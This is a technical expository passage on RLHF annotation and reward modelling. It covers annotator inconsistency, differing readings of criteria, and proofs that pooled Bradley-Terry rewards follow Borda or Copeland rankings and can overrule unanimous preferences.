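The test works only if the 20 matching questions mean the same thing to both groups. Wallin and Huang give a numerical example of what happens when a researcher wrongly assumes this. Two groups respond to five questions, three of which are neutral. On the fourth and fifth, people in the first group have log-odds 0.6 and 0.8 higher than people in the second group with the same level of the trait. If the researcher assumes that the fifth question is neutral, the three neutral questions appear biased by −0.8 each and the fourth by −0.2, and the first group's estimated average on the trait rises by 0.8. The correct and mistaken models predict the same responses, so more data would not show which is correct.

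Assuming that most questions are neutral gives the right result in this example. It is less likely to help with ordinary preference data, where annotators apply the same criterion to every pair. If everyone at Vendor 2 reads "helpful" as supportive on every pair, their labels will look like those of people who prefer warmth. As with utilities, the developer needs an assumption that can't be learned from the labels.

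Survey researchers distinguish degrees of invariance. As *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) explains, metric invariance means that each question is equally closely tied to the underlying trait in every group. Scalar invariance also requires people at the same level of the trait to give the same average response, and comparing group averages requires at least partial scalar invariance. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) finds that metric invariance generally holds between Black and White respondents in four American datasets but scalar invariance does not, so a Black and a White respondent with the same attitudes may score differently. By contrast, *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) finds that, between hate speech annotators above and below the age of 33, only a stricter condition fails, which also requires the amount of random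 error to be equal.

Comparing answers avoids this kind of difference in severity, but it doesn't solve Farah and Gil's problem, because they differ in how much weight they give to information and support.

### Responses without a settled preference

Annotators may also answer without having a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many people apparently had no stable opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes. Survey results can change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know", an option that not every annotation task offers.

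In other cases, people care about the matter but have no ready-made ranking, so they form one when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference in a 1995 paper. Ghafouri and colleagues describe two ways the question can then affect the response. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. In the preference reversals that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971, people chose A over B but gave B the higher number when they rated each option. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings, not ratings, so for any annotator whose preferences reverse in this way, which answer counted as better depended on the format.

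Annotators who have no preference and pick at random weaken a pooled preference but don't reverse it. Suppose 80% of the annotators who have a preference choose A over B, but 30% of all annotators have none and pick at random. A's win rate falls from 80% to 71%, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90. At a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of A by about 7,700 instead of about a million. If the annotators without a preference always pick the first answer on the screen, or the longer one, their labels do more damage because they teach the model a preference that nobody holds.

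Constructed preferences still contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that a developer can reasonably train on that. They sort responses into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the response | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Very different scores for the same content, with no plausible reason to care | Exclude it or give it less weight |
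| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot | Scores change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps still forming | Similar scores across occasions and wordings | Use it for training |

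To tell them apart, a developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or check whether someone takes a coherent position across several questions about the same value.

### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two existing datasets. One was PRISM, in which people rated models' replies in their own conversations. The other was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle was the example for 0, and a request for help with trafficking children was the example for 100. Participants placed everything else according to their own values, and Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

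Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person and counted a difference of at least 15 points between the two ratings as an inconsistency. They report rates of 20% in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, but people may have had good reasons for some of the differences in both datasets.

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical answers as well as identical prompts. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold gives a much higher rate of inconsistency, 55% of 43,933 pairs. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with up to four replies to each opening message, which would give at most about 48,000 pairs of replies to the same message. The larger pool therefore probably consists mostly of such pairs, and people who scored those replies differently were doing what the researchers asked.

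The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies are cases in which the person rated the prompt judged more harmful higher, as expected.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply by the same model to the same prompt. One person scored a standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference that was still forming. In one case of a constructed preference, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply can seem either balanced or evasive. In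 one of the artefacts, someone gave scores of 91 and 50 to a reply that only repeated the user's message.

These cases show that people sometimes score identical content very differently, but the researchers selected them for that reason, so they don't show how often this happens. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. The scores may also depend on the other replies shown. Someone might give a polite greeting 100 beside three poor replies and 50 beside three better ones.

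In PluriHarms, the same person's ratings of two prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of the decisions are debatable. Both prompts in one pair are requests for ways to find weaknesses in an app, but only one includes the phrase "without exploiting them". Elsewhere in the same analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues expect a phrase that signals safe intent to lower the rating.

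Carelessness could explain some of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the prompts.

### What filtering changed

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but the detailed results in the appendix support smaller effects.

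Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency within themes, such as privacy. They divided the variance of a person's ratings on one theme by the variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from all her ratings. A ratio of 1 means she rated prompts on the theme no more alike than random ones. When they split the annotators at the median, the more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Since each half contributes equally to the overall average, removing the less consistent half would raise that average by only about 6.6 points.

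To count flipped judgements, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the result on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% in the abstract appears to combine both sets of changes (28 of 150), but a developer who filters out less consistent annotators would cause only the 17.

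A change on 11% of prompts would still matter, but the ratio doesn't establish that the removed annotators were unreliable. Suppose one annotator gives 100 to anything at least moderately risky and 0 to everything else, while another gives 100 only to serious risks and 0 to everything else. They rate five privacy prompts, three moderately risky and two seriously risky. The first annotator gives all five prompts 100, so her ratio is zero. The second gives three of them 0 and two 100, so her ratio is much higher, even though both apply a fixed rule perfectly.

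PluriHarms could have this problem because Li and colleagues wrote versions of each request at 11 levels of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between an annotator's ratio and average harm rating, and concluded that inconsistent annotators are biased towards permissive judgements. But strict and lenient annotators who never contradict themselves could produce the same pattern. Filtering by this ratio may therefore impose a stricter standard instead of removing noise. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

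### Why consistency checks miss a different reading

Gil would pass the consistency checks, because he would choose the condolences whatever the order of the answers or the wording of the user's message. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone like Gil can be very consistent because he has a real preference about something other than what the developer meant to ask. A filter based on consistency would classify his labels as genuine preferences and keep them for training.

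Rewording the criterion might expose the problem. If the developer asked which answer "assists the user effectively", Gil might switch to the list. But Ghafouri and colleagues treat that phrase as equivalent to "helpful", so their checks would record the switch as a constructed preference, even though Gil had answered two different questions consistently.

They recommend checking whether annotators read the criteria differently through differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, comparisons of how responses cluster in different populations, and interviews about how annotators understand the criteria. These methods cost more than consistency checks. By their estimate, checking consistency by repeating 5% of the items adds about $250 to a $5,000 project, while a package that includes tests across groups and interviews with 10 to 20 annotators adds at least 50% to the cost.

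### Telling annotators how to read the question

Developers can reply that if they define "helpful" for annotators, they don't need to find out how each one interprets it. Clearer guidelines helped raise agreement between annotators in HelpSteer2, and OpenAI selected InstructGPT's annotators partly for their agreement with its researchers. By contrast, Anthropic said that for HH-RLHF, an early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, it "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what the two words meant (quoted in Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*).

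Standardising the question makes labels more comparable. If the guidelines define a helpful answer as one that gives the user the information she asked for, Farah and Gil will both choose the list. But whoever wrote the guidelines has decided that information matters more than comfort, and even perfect agreement between annotators wouldn't show that users want information more than comfort.

Filtering out disputed pairs also raises agreement, but it removes the cases that annotators interpret differently, so the model must extrapolate to them from easier ones. According to an analysis cited by Xu and colleagues, reports on major models virtually stopped describing annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

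Developers can also write the standard down and have a model apply it. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares answers using a list of principles. According to an Anthropic description quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the model draws one principle from the list for each judgement. If every principle is equally likely to be drawn, adding a near-duplicate of a privacy principle to a long list nearly doubles that principle's influence. Whoever edits the list can therefore change the trade-off between values without stating that one matters more than another.

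Rubrics give an AI judge more specific criteria and explicit weights, which makes the trade-off between criteria easier to see. Using a single judge also removes differences between annotators, but in choosing the judge, the developer chooses one reading of the criteria.

### How much discretion principles leave

Buyl and colleagues studied what happens when a list of principles doesn't settle which answer is better. They call the freedom this leaves to annotators "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges. Suppose a user says he is tired and has trouble concentrating. The principles of being accurate, referring people to experts and reducing anxiety may each favour a different answer, and the annotator has to decide which principle matters most.

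To measure discretion, they took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project on public input, and applied them to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o stated which answer each principle favoured, if any. This gives three possible results:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
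- **Conflict:** different principles favour different answers.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs. The list did not determine a label for those pairs, or for pairs where none of the principles favored either option.

Where the principles had a consensus, human labels also went against it on 28.9% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that annotators misread or ignored the principles. But the HH-RLHF annotators had no such list. The principles came from a different project, and Anthropic had let the annotators rely on their own intuitions. A consensus can also rest on a single principle if the other 20 are indifferent.

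The measure also depends on GPT-4o's reading of the principles, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked GPT-4o directly which HH-RLHF answer was better, its choice contradicted the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's lower rate is unsurprising because its reading of the principles defined the consensus.

Buyl and colleagues also used the conflicts to work out which principles each set of labels favoured. In HH-RLHF, human labels gave high priority to rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism, and low priority to being helpful and protecting free speech. Reward models that the team trained on these labels put 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human labels. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed about 36% of the pairs, and DeepSeek-V3 reversed 53%. A developer who had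 replaced the human annotators with one of these three models would have changed the trade-offs between principles without editing the principles themselves. Newer models may differ, but a developer could run the same test on them.

The wording of the question matters for human annotators too. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which answer is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. The order of the two principles in a pair differed between the overall and helpfulness labels for 26% of pairs, and between the overall and safety labels for 32%. People asked which answer was "better" were therefore not judging by helpfulness alone or safety alone.

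Drafting principles more carefully can reduce discretion only so far. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles covers more cases but is also likely to create more conflicts. Making principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more cases that no principle covers.

### Asking the public to write the standard

If someone has to choose the standard, developers can involve the people it will affect. Buyl and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI as a way to learn principles from users instead of having developers define them arbitrarily. In its collective alignment work, OpenAI similarly asks members of the public how its models should behave.

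A standard written with public input has a better claim to represent people than one written only by a company's staff, but the organisers still decide whom to invite and how to combine the responses. Participants may also understand the same principle differently, as annotators do. Suppose 70% of participants support "be honest about bad news" and 65% support "comfort people in distress". Both principles pass, but the votes don't determine how a model should answer the bereaved user. Some people who voted for honesty may have been thinking of a medical diagnosis, and others of criticism of a poem. The organisers could find out by asking participants to judge specific answers, but they would then be collecting preference labels again and would have to check whether everyone read the question the same way.

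## What does a pooled reward measure when people want different things?

Suppose all annotators read the question the same way and never make a mistake, but they want different answers. A developer pools their labels and fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual. With enough labels, these scores rank the answers by Borda score, which is an answer's average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative.

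This holds if the model can give each answer its own score and the developer draws both answers in each pair at random from the same pool. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on rating players from tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957, but all four assumed that win rates followed the Bradley-Terry model. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues connected Zermelo's ratings to Borda voting in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for RLHF with "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who gave the label.

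### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Write P(a,c) for the share of annotators who prefer a to c, and suppose each pair of answers to a prompt appears equally often. Since each label pushes the two scores apart by the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, the average push on a's score from this pair is P(a,c) − σ(r(a) − r(c)). At the best fit, the pushes from all the pairs that include a cancel out:

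Σ P(a,c) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)), summing over every other answer c

The left side adds up a's actual win rates, and the right side adds up the win rates the model predicts. Each predicted rate may be wrong, but the average for each answer matches the actual average.

Suppose a has a higher fitted score than b. The model then predicts that a beats each of the other answers more often than b does, and that a beats b more than half of the time. a's average predicted win rate is therefore higher than b's. Since predicted and actual averages are equal, a also has the higher Borda score. By the same reasoning, answers with equal fitted scores have equal Borda scores, so fitted scores and Borda scores must rank the answers in the same order.

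If an answer never loses, its fitted score grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order of the answers. DPO minimises the same loss, so the result also covers the reward implicit in a DPO policy, provided the policy can take any form. At the exact optimum, training multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that increases with its Borda score.

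If developers choose pairs in some other way, each answer's total predicted wins still equal its actual wins. But the answers will have faced different opponents, so the fitted order can differ from the Borda order.

The order can also differ because a real reward model computes its scores from the text and can't set each one freely. Suppose a model scores answers only by length, and each extra word changes the score by the same amount. Everyone ranks a 100-word answer first, a 110-word answer second and a 10-word answer last. The best fit gives longer answers higher scores, because that agrees with two of the three pairwise comparisons. The 110-word answer therefore gets the top score, although everyone prefers the 100-word one. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that reward models whose scores are linear in fixed features of the text, and some richer models, can reverse a unanimous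 preference. These proofs don't establish how often such reversals happen in large networks, which are far more flexible than a rule about length.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that an answer's Borda score equals the share of answers that a person ranks below it, counting ties as half, averaged over all the people. A pooled reward therefore does compare people, because it counts moving an answer up one place the same for every person and at every point in the ranking.

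### When a third answer decides the winner

Suppose 51% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins, its Borda score against the other two, and its fitted Bradley-Terry score, with A's set to zero.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0 |
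| B | 49% | – | 100% | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 0.245 | −0.80 |

A beats each of the other two in a pairwise majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but B gets the highest score. The fitted scores predict that B beats A 67% of the time, but only 49% of annotators prefer B to A. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of producing B rather than A by about 1,200 relative to the reference policy.

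If the developer removes C and retrains, A scores 0.04 above B, and the policy multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1.5. Arrow's condition about third options rules out this kind of change. B comes first whenever C makes up more than 2% of the pool from which the developer draws pairs, so C can have this effect even when it is rare. The answers in that pool usually come from a language model, so the kinds of answers the model tends to produce affect what the reward measures. If the pool contains few answers with traditional values, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues found, an answer's Borda score is mostly its chance of beating secular answers.

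B may still be the better choice. Every annotator ranks it first or second, whereas 49% rank A last. If each step in the ranking is worth one point to everyone, B is worth 1.49 points on average and A 1.02. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring compromises that no group strongly objects to, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. But the labels would be the same if the 51% valued A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the 49% valued B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. A would then be worth 5.1 on average and B still 1.49.

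Borda does not always favour compromises. Suppose one person ranks three answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, so that A is a compromise. Now suppose they rank them A, B, C and C, B, A instead, so that A is one person's favourite and the other's last choice. In both cases, the two people split evenly on each pair of answers, so every answer has a Borda score of 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these cases to prove that, among voting rules that award points for each place in a ranking, Borda is essentially the only one that a developer can compute from win rates alone.

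Borda voting can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the 51% falsely rank B last, B's score falls to 0.49 and C's rises to 0.50, so A comes first with 0.51. This works only if almost all of them do it. Contractors who don't use the finished model have little reason to try, but users who rate a product they depend on have more to gain.

### Near-duplicate answers

Adding copies of C to the pool has the same effect as showing C more often. A developer can easily do this by accident, because language models tend to produce the same few answers in different words. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three groups of annotators whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A beats B in 64% of their comparisons, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 55%. The table shows each answer's average win rate against the others, before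 and after the developer adds an exact copy of C.

| | Three answers | With a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 54.5% | 51.3% |
| B | 50.0% | 54.7% |
| C | 45.5% | 47.0% |

B moves from second to first because it does well against C, and that comparison now counts twice. No annotator has changed their preferences, and the extra answer contains nothing new.

Deleting exact copies would solve this case, but paraphrases are harder to remove because someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as one. Procaccia and colleagues instead give each answer a weight and multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both answers. They represent every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset.

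In their illustration, the space is a square with answers at three corners. The top-right answer has a weight of 0.375. When they add a new answer close to it, the two together have a weight of 0.42, and the weights of the others fall only slightly. The weighted loss ranks answers by a weighted Borda score, in which a group of near-duplicates counts roughly as one opponent. In the example with A, B and C, A comes first again if C and its copy each receive half of C's original weight.

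Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough duplicate hardly changes the weighted scores if each annotator's values change smoothly across the space. They also tested the method on answers to "Describe Paris", using GPT-4o mini to write the answers and simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art with the ordinary loss, but left the scores roughly the same with the weighted loss.

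The test covers one prompt and uses simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. The weights also depend on how the developer represents the answers. A strange answer far from all the others gets a large weight, even if nobody would consider it a sensible alternative. The method therefore relies on a decision about which answers should count as alternatives, instead of on which answers happened to be sampled.

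### Many small losses against a few large gains

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but can seriously harm students who need the grant to afford college.

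Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer one unit worse for 80% of users, because it takes up space, and 10 units better for the other 20%. Mentioning it then adds 1.2 units per user on average. If everyone reliably chooses the answer they prefer, the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons with the one that doesn't. As with any 80-to-20 split, a KL penalty weight of 0.1 then makes the policy almost never mention the grant unless the starting model strongly favoured doing so. The labels would be the same if the minority gained 1,000 units each instead of 10.

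When people choose unreliably, their labels can partly reflect how strongly they prefer an answer. If everyone's choice sharpness is 1 on these units, the majority picks the information 27% of the time and the minority almost always, so the information wins 42% of comparisons. With a sharpness of 0.1, the majority picks it 48% of the time and the minority 73%, so it wins 53%. The labels now agree with average utility, but only because everybody chooses almost at random. When choices are that noisy, the probability of choosing an answer rises nearly in proportion to its value. But if someone already chooses an answer almost every time, valuing it more hardly changes her labels.

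Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed the loss of intensity in a small simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. Half of the people valued each option from 0.8 upwards at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero. Each option's average value was therefore its number, so the options near 1 were the best on average. But the options from 0.8 upwards had Borda scores of 0.45 to 0.55, the same as options numbered 0.35 to 0.45. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda scores, not the average values.

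If users could report their utilities on a common scale, a developer could fit the average directly with ordinary least-squares regression. This would preserve the grant information, but it would also give people with extreme preferences great influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a minority could be dangerous. In the grant example, the reason to give the minority more influence is how much the information helps them, which the comparisons don't record.

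If a student mentions her family's income in the prompt, the model can learn to discuss the grant with her, but the conflict remains for students who don't mention it.

### When pooling keeps the right order

Scores fitted to pooled comparisons can still rank answers by average utility if people's differences behave like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues get this result by assuming that the difference between a person's utility for an answer and the population's average utility for it is independent from one answer to the next and follows the same distribution for every answer. They also assume that even a small advantage in average utility changes some people's choices.

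To see why, suppose a has a higher average utility than b. The differences for a and b follow the same distribution, so neither answer has an advantage apart from its average, and a wins more than half of their comparisons. By the same argument, a does at least as well as b against every other answer, so its Borda score is higher. Borda scores therefore put the answers in the right order, but the distances between the scores may be wrong, and those distances also affect the policy.

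The condition fails if some answers divide people more than others. The grant information is very useful to some users and a minor nuisance to others, while everyone may value general advice on essays about equally. Real answers may well differ in this way, since Zhang, Wang and colleagues could partly predict which pairs of answers annotators would disagree about.

The order can be wrong even if the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example:

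| | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.60 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.25 |

The 10% who value B at 1 are among the 40% who get nothing from A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. Majority voting and average utility both rank A first, B second and C third. But B's large majority over C gives it the highest Borda score, so a pooled reward ranks B first.

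### Two populations with the same labels

A different loss function can't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations that choose between a and b. Everyone values a at 0.

| | Value of b to half the people | Value of b to the other half | Average value of b | Share who prefer b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

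On average, b is better than a in the first population and worse in the second, but half of the people in each population choose b. Any method that uses only pooled comparisons must give the same result for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 50% more precise but doesn't show which population produced it.

This example assumes that people choose without error. Noisy choices carry some information about intensity, but Procaccia and colleagues prove that it isn't enough. In one of their populations, everyone values b at 0.69 more than a and follows the Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness of 1, so a wins a third of the time. In the other, half strongly prefer b and the rest slightly prefer a. If the first half value b at 13.8 more than a and the second half value it at 0.69 less, a still wins a third of the time, but b's average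 advantage is 6.6. Strengthening the first half's preference increases this average without limit, and a tiny adjustment to the other half's preference keeps the win rate at exactly one third.

To choose between such populations, a developer needs another source of information or an assumption about how strongly people's preferences can differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat scores learned from comparisons as expected utilities.

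### A defence based on single labels

Borda can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, which many voting theorists regard as a serious fault. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF still works well in practice. Their explanation is that developers normally collect only one label per pair. They assume that every possible pair of answers to a prompt gets exactly one label, that different annotators may label different pairs, and that the labels may form cycles. An answer that beats all the others in these labels gets the highest score, and if the labels form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce it.

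Every recorded win rate is now either 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score depends only on how many opponents it beats. An answer that beats them all must come first.

But the winner in these labels may not be the winner in the population, because only one person labels each pair. In the example where 51% rank the answers A, B, C and 49% rank them B, C, A, suppose three randomly chosen annotators each label a different pair. B then beats both of the others in 49% of such datasets, although A is the population's Condorcet winner. A beats both in only 26%. In the remaining 25%, the labels form a cycle and all three answers get the same score. If one randomly chosen annotator labels all three pairs, as when InstructGPT's annotators ranked a set of answers, the reward follows that annotator's ranking, so A comes first 51% of the time.

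A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose thousands of prompts have answers of the same three kinds, with the same division of opinion. Answers like A beat answers like B in 51% of the labels, and answers like B always beat answers like C. A network that gives similar answers similar scores has to fit these rates, so its scores again follow the Borda order. The theorem applies to each prompt separately, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise, so it is a weak explanation of RLHF's success.

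Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental" because it results from the cost of collecting more labels. They recommend a different loss for developers who can afford several labels per pair.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

When each pair has several labels, a developer can replace them with the majority's choice before fitting the scores, as many projects already do. Win rates above 50% then become 1, and those below become 0. The equation for the best fit still holds, but its left side now counts how many opponents an answer beats in a majority vote. The fitted scores therefore rank answers by the number of majority votes they win, a rule that Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951.

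In the three-answer example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. Xiao and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner always gets the highest score under this rule if every annotator ranks all the answers and the model can score each answer freely. The rule also never reverses a unanimous preference. When several people judge each pair, the majority label is more likely than a single person's label to match the population's choice, although reliably detecting a 51% majority takes a very large sample.

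Near-duplicate answers can change the result even with majority labels. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each answer wins one contest and all three tie. After the developer adds a copy of C, B wins two contests and comes first.

A developer can choose the voting rule explicitly instead of accepting the one implied by the loss function. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that both Borda and Copeland require only the win rates for each pair. A developer could therefore train a model to predict those rates and then apply either rule, or compare their results, without collecting new labels. Neither rule could recover how much people care, however.

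In the Pell Grant case, taking the majority's choice before training loses even more information. It discards the labels from the 20% of users who need the grant information, so the preference of the other 80% appears unanimous. With only two answers to compare, nothing in the data then limits how far the score for the grant information can fall.

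## How much can pooling cost the people whose labels are pooled?

In the Pell Grant example, training helped most users but left a minority worse off. Pooling can also produce a reward model that scores one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

### How a reward can overrule everyone

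The proof concerns linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. The features are fixed, and training sets only the weights. Developers build something similar when they freeze a language model and train a single final layer on its internal representation of the text.

Suppose the features are an answer's length in words and its warmth on a scale from 0 to 100. Seventy per cent of annotators like long, warm answers and value one point of warmth as much as two extra words. The other 30% want short answers and don't care about warmth. Everyone compares every pair without mistakes, and training finds the weights that best fit the labels.

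| | Length in words | Warmth | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 100 | 1.07 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 0.66 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 99 | 1 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers D to C. The majority gains more from the extra point of warmth than it loses from the missing word, and the minority likes the shorter answer. But the fitted weights are 0.41 per hundred words and 0.24 per hundred points of warmth, so the missing word lowers D's score more than the extra warmth raises it, and the model ranks C above D. With other weights, the model could have reproduced any one annotator's ranking exactly.

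The error arises because the same two weights have to fit all six pairs. A label can now move two scores apart only by changing the weights, and its effect on a weight is proportional to how much the answers differ in that feature. A and C differ by 100 points of warmth and C and D by one, so a label on A and C has up to a hundred times as much influence on the warmth weight. The annotators disagree 70 to 30 on all the pairs with large differences, so their compromise on those pairs determines the weights, and the pair on which they agree has little effect.

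A model that can score each answer separately doesn't have this problem if every pair appears equally often. Anyone who prefers C to some third answer also prefers D to it, so D wins at least as often as C against every other answer. D also beats C directly, so it has the higher Borda score and the higher reward.

Replacing the labels with majority choices doesn't help. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. Their alternative considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the answers that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that wins the most majority votes, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also uses linear programming to find rewards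 that respect unanimous preferences and any consistent majority ranking. To use such methods, a developer has to know which preferences are unanimous, and they can't learn this from a dataset with one label per pair.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. In their proof, the two misranked answers are almost identical, as in the table. At a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the gap between C and D would change their relative odds by less than 2%. The theorem shows that pooling through a restricted model can fail to preserve even the clearest agreement, but it doesn't show that users would notice.

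### Would a richer reward model help?

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that more flexible rewards can fail in the same way. The paper allows the reward to be a polynomial in the features, of any fixed degree d, and constructs a set of d² + d + 2 answers that makes it fail. Eight answers are enough for degree 2, and 112 for degree 10. Two groups of annotators disagree about every pair of answers except one. The paper positions the answers so that a linear function already gives the ideal scores for the contested pairs, and the polynomial's extra terms can't improve on them. But that function ranks the remaining pair in the opposite order from both groups. A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters are suitably limited.

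These proofs fix the model first and then construct a dataset on which it fails. A reward model flexible enough to score every answer in that dataset separately would match the unanimous preference. The results therefore show that no fixed model of these kinds is guaranteed to match unanimous preferences on every dataset, but they don't show how often a reward model with billions of parameters fails on ordinary data.

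Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters most when a developer trains on written principles instead of people's choices. If each principle counts as a voter, an answer that is both more helpful and less toxic than another could get the lower reward. Such unanimity is rare in a large group of annotators but common among a handful of principles. They also prove that, under further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the compared answers differ by equal amounts and in all directions equally often. C and D would then have as much influence as any other pair. Real answers aren't spaced this way, but a developer could choose or reweight comparisons to get closer. Even in the ideal case, the reward can still contradict a consistent majority ranking.

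Richer features also expose disagreements that no score can represent. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. If the features don't distinguish A from C, the model must give them the same score and predict an even split between them. An extra feature lets the model tell all three apart, but the win rates fail the triangle test, so no three scores fit them.

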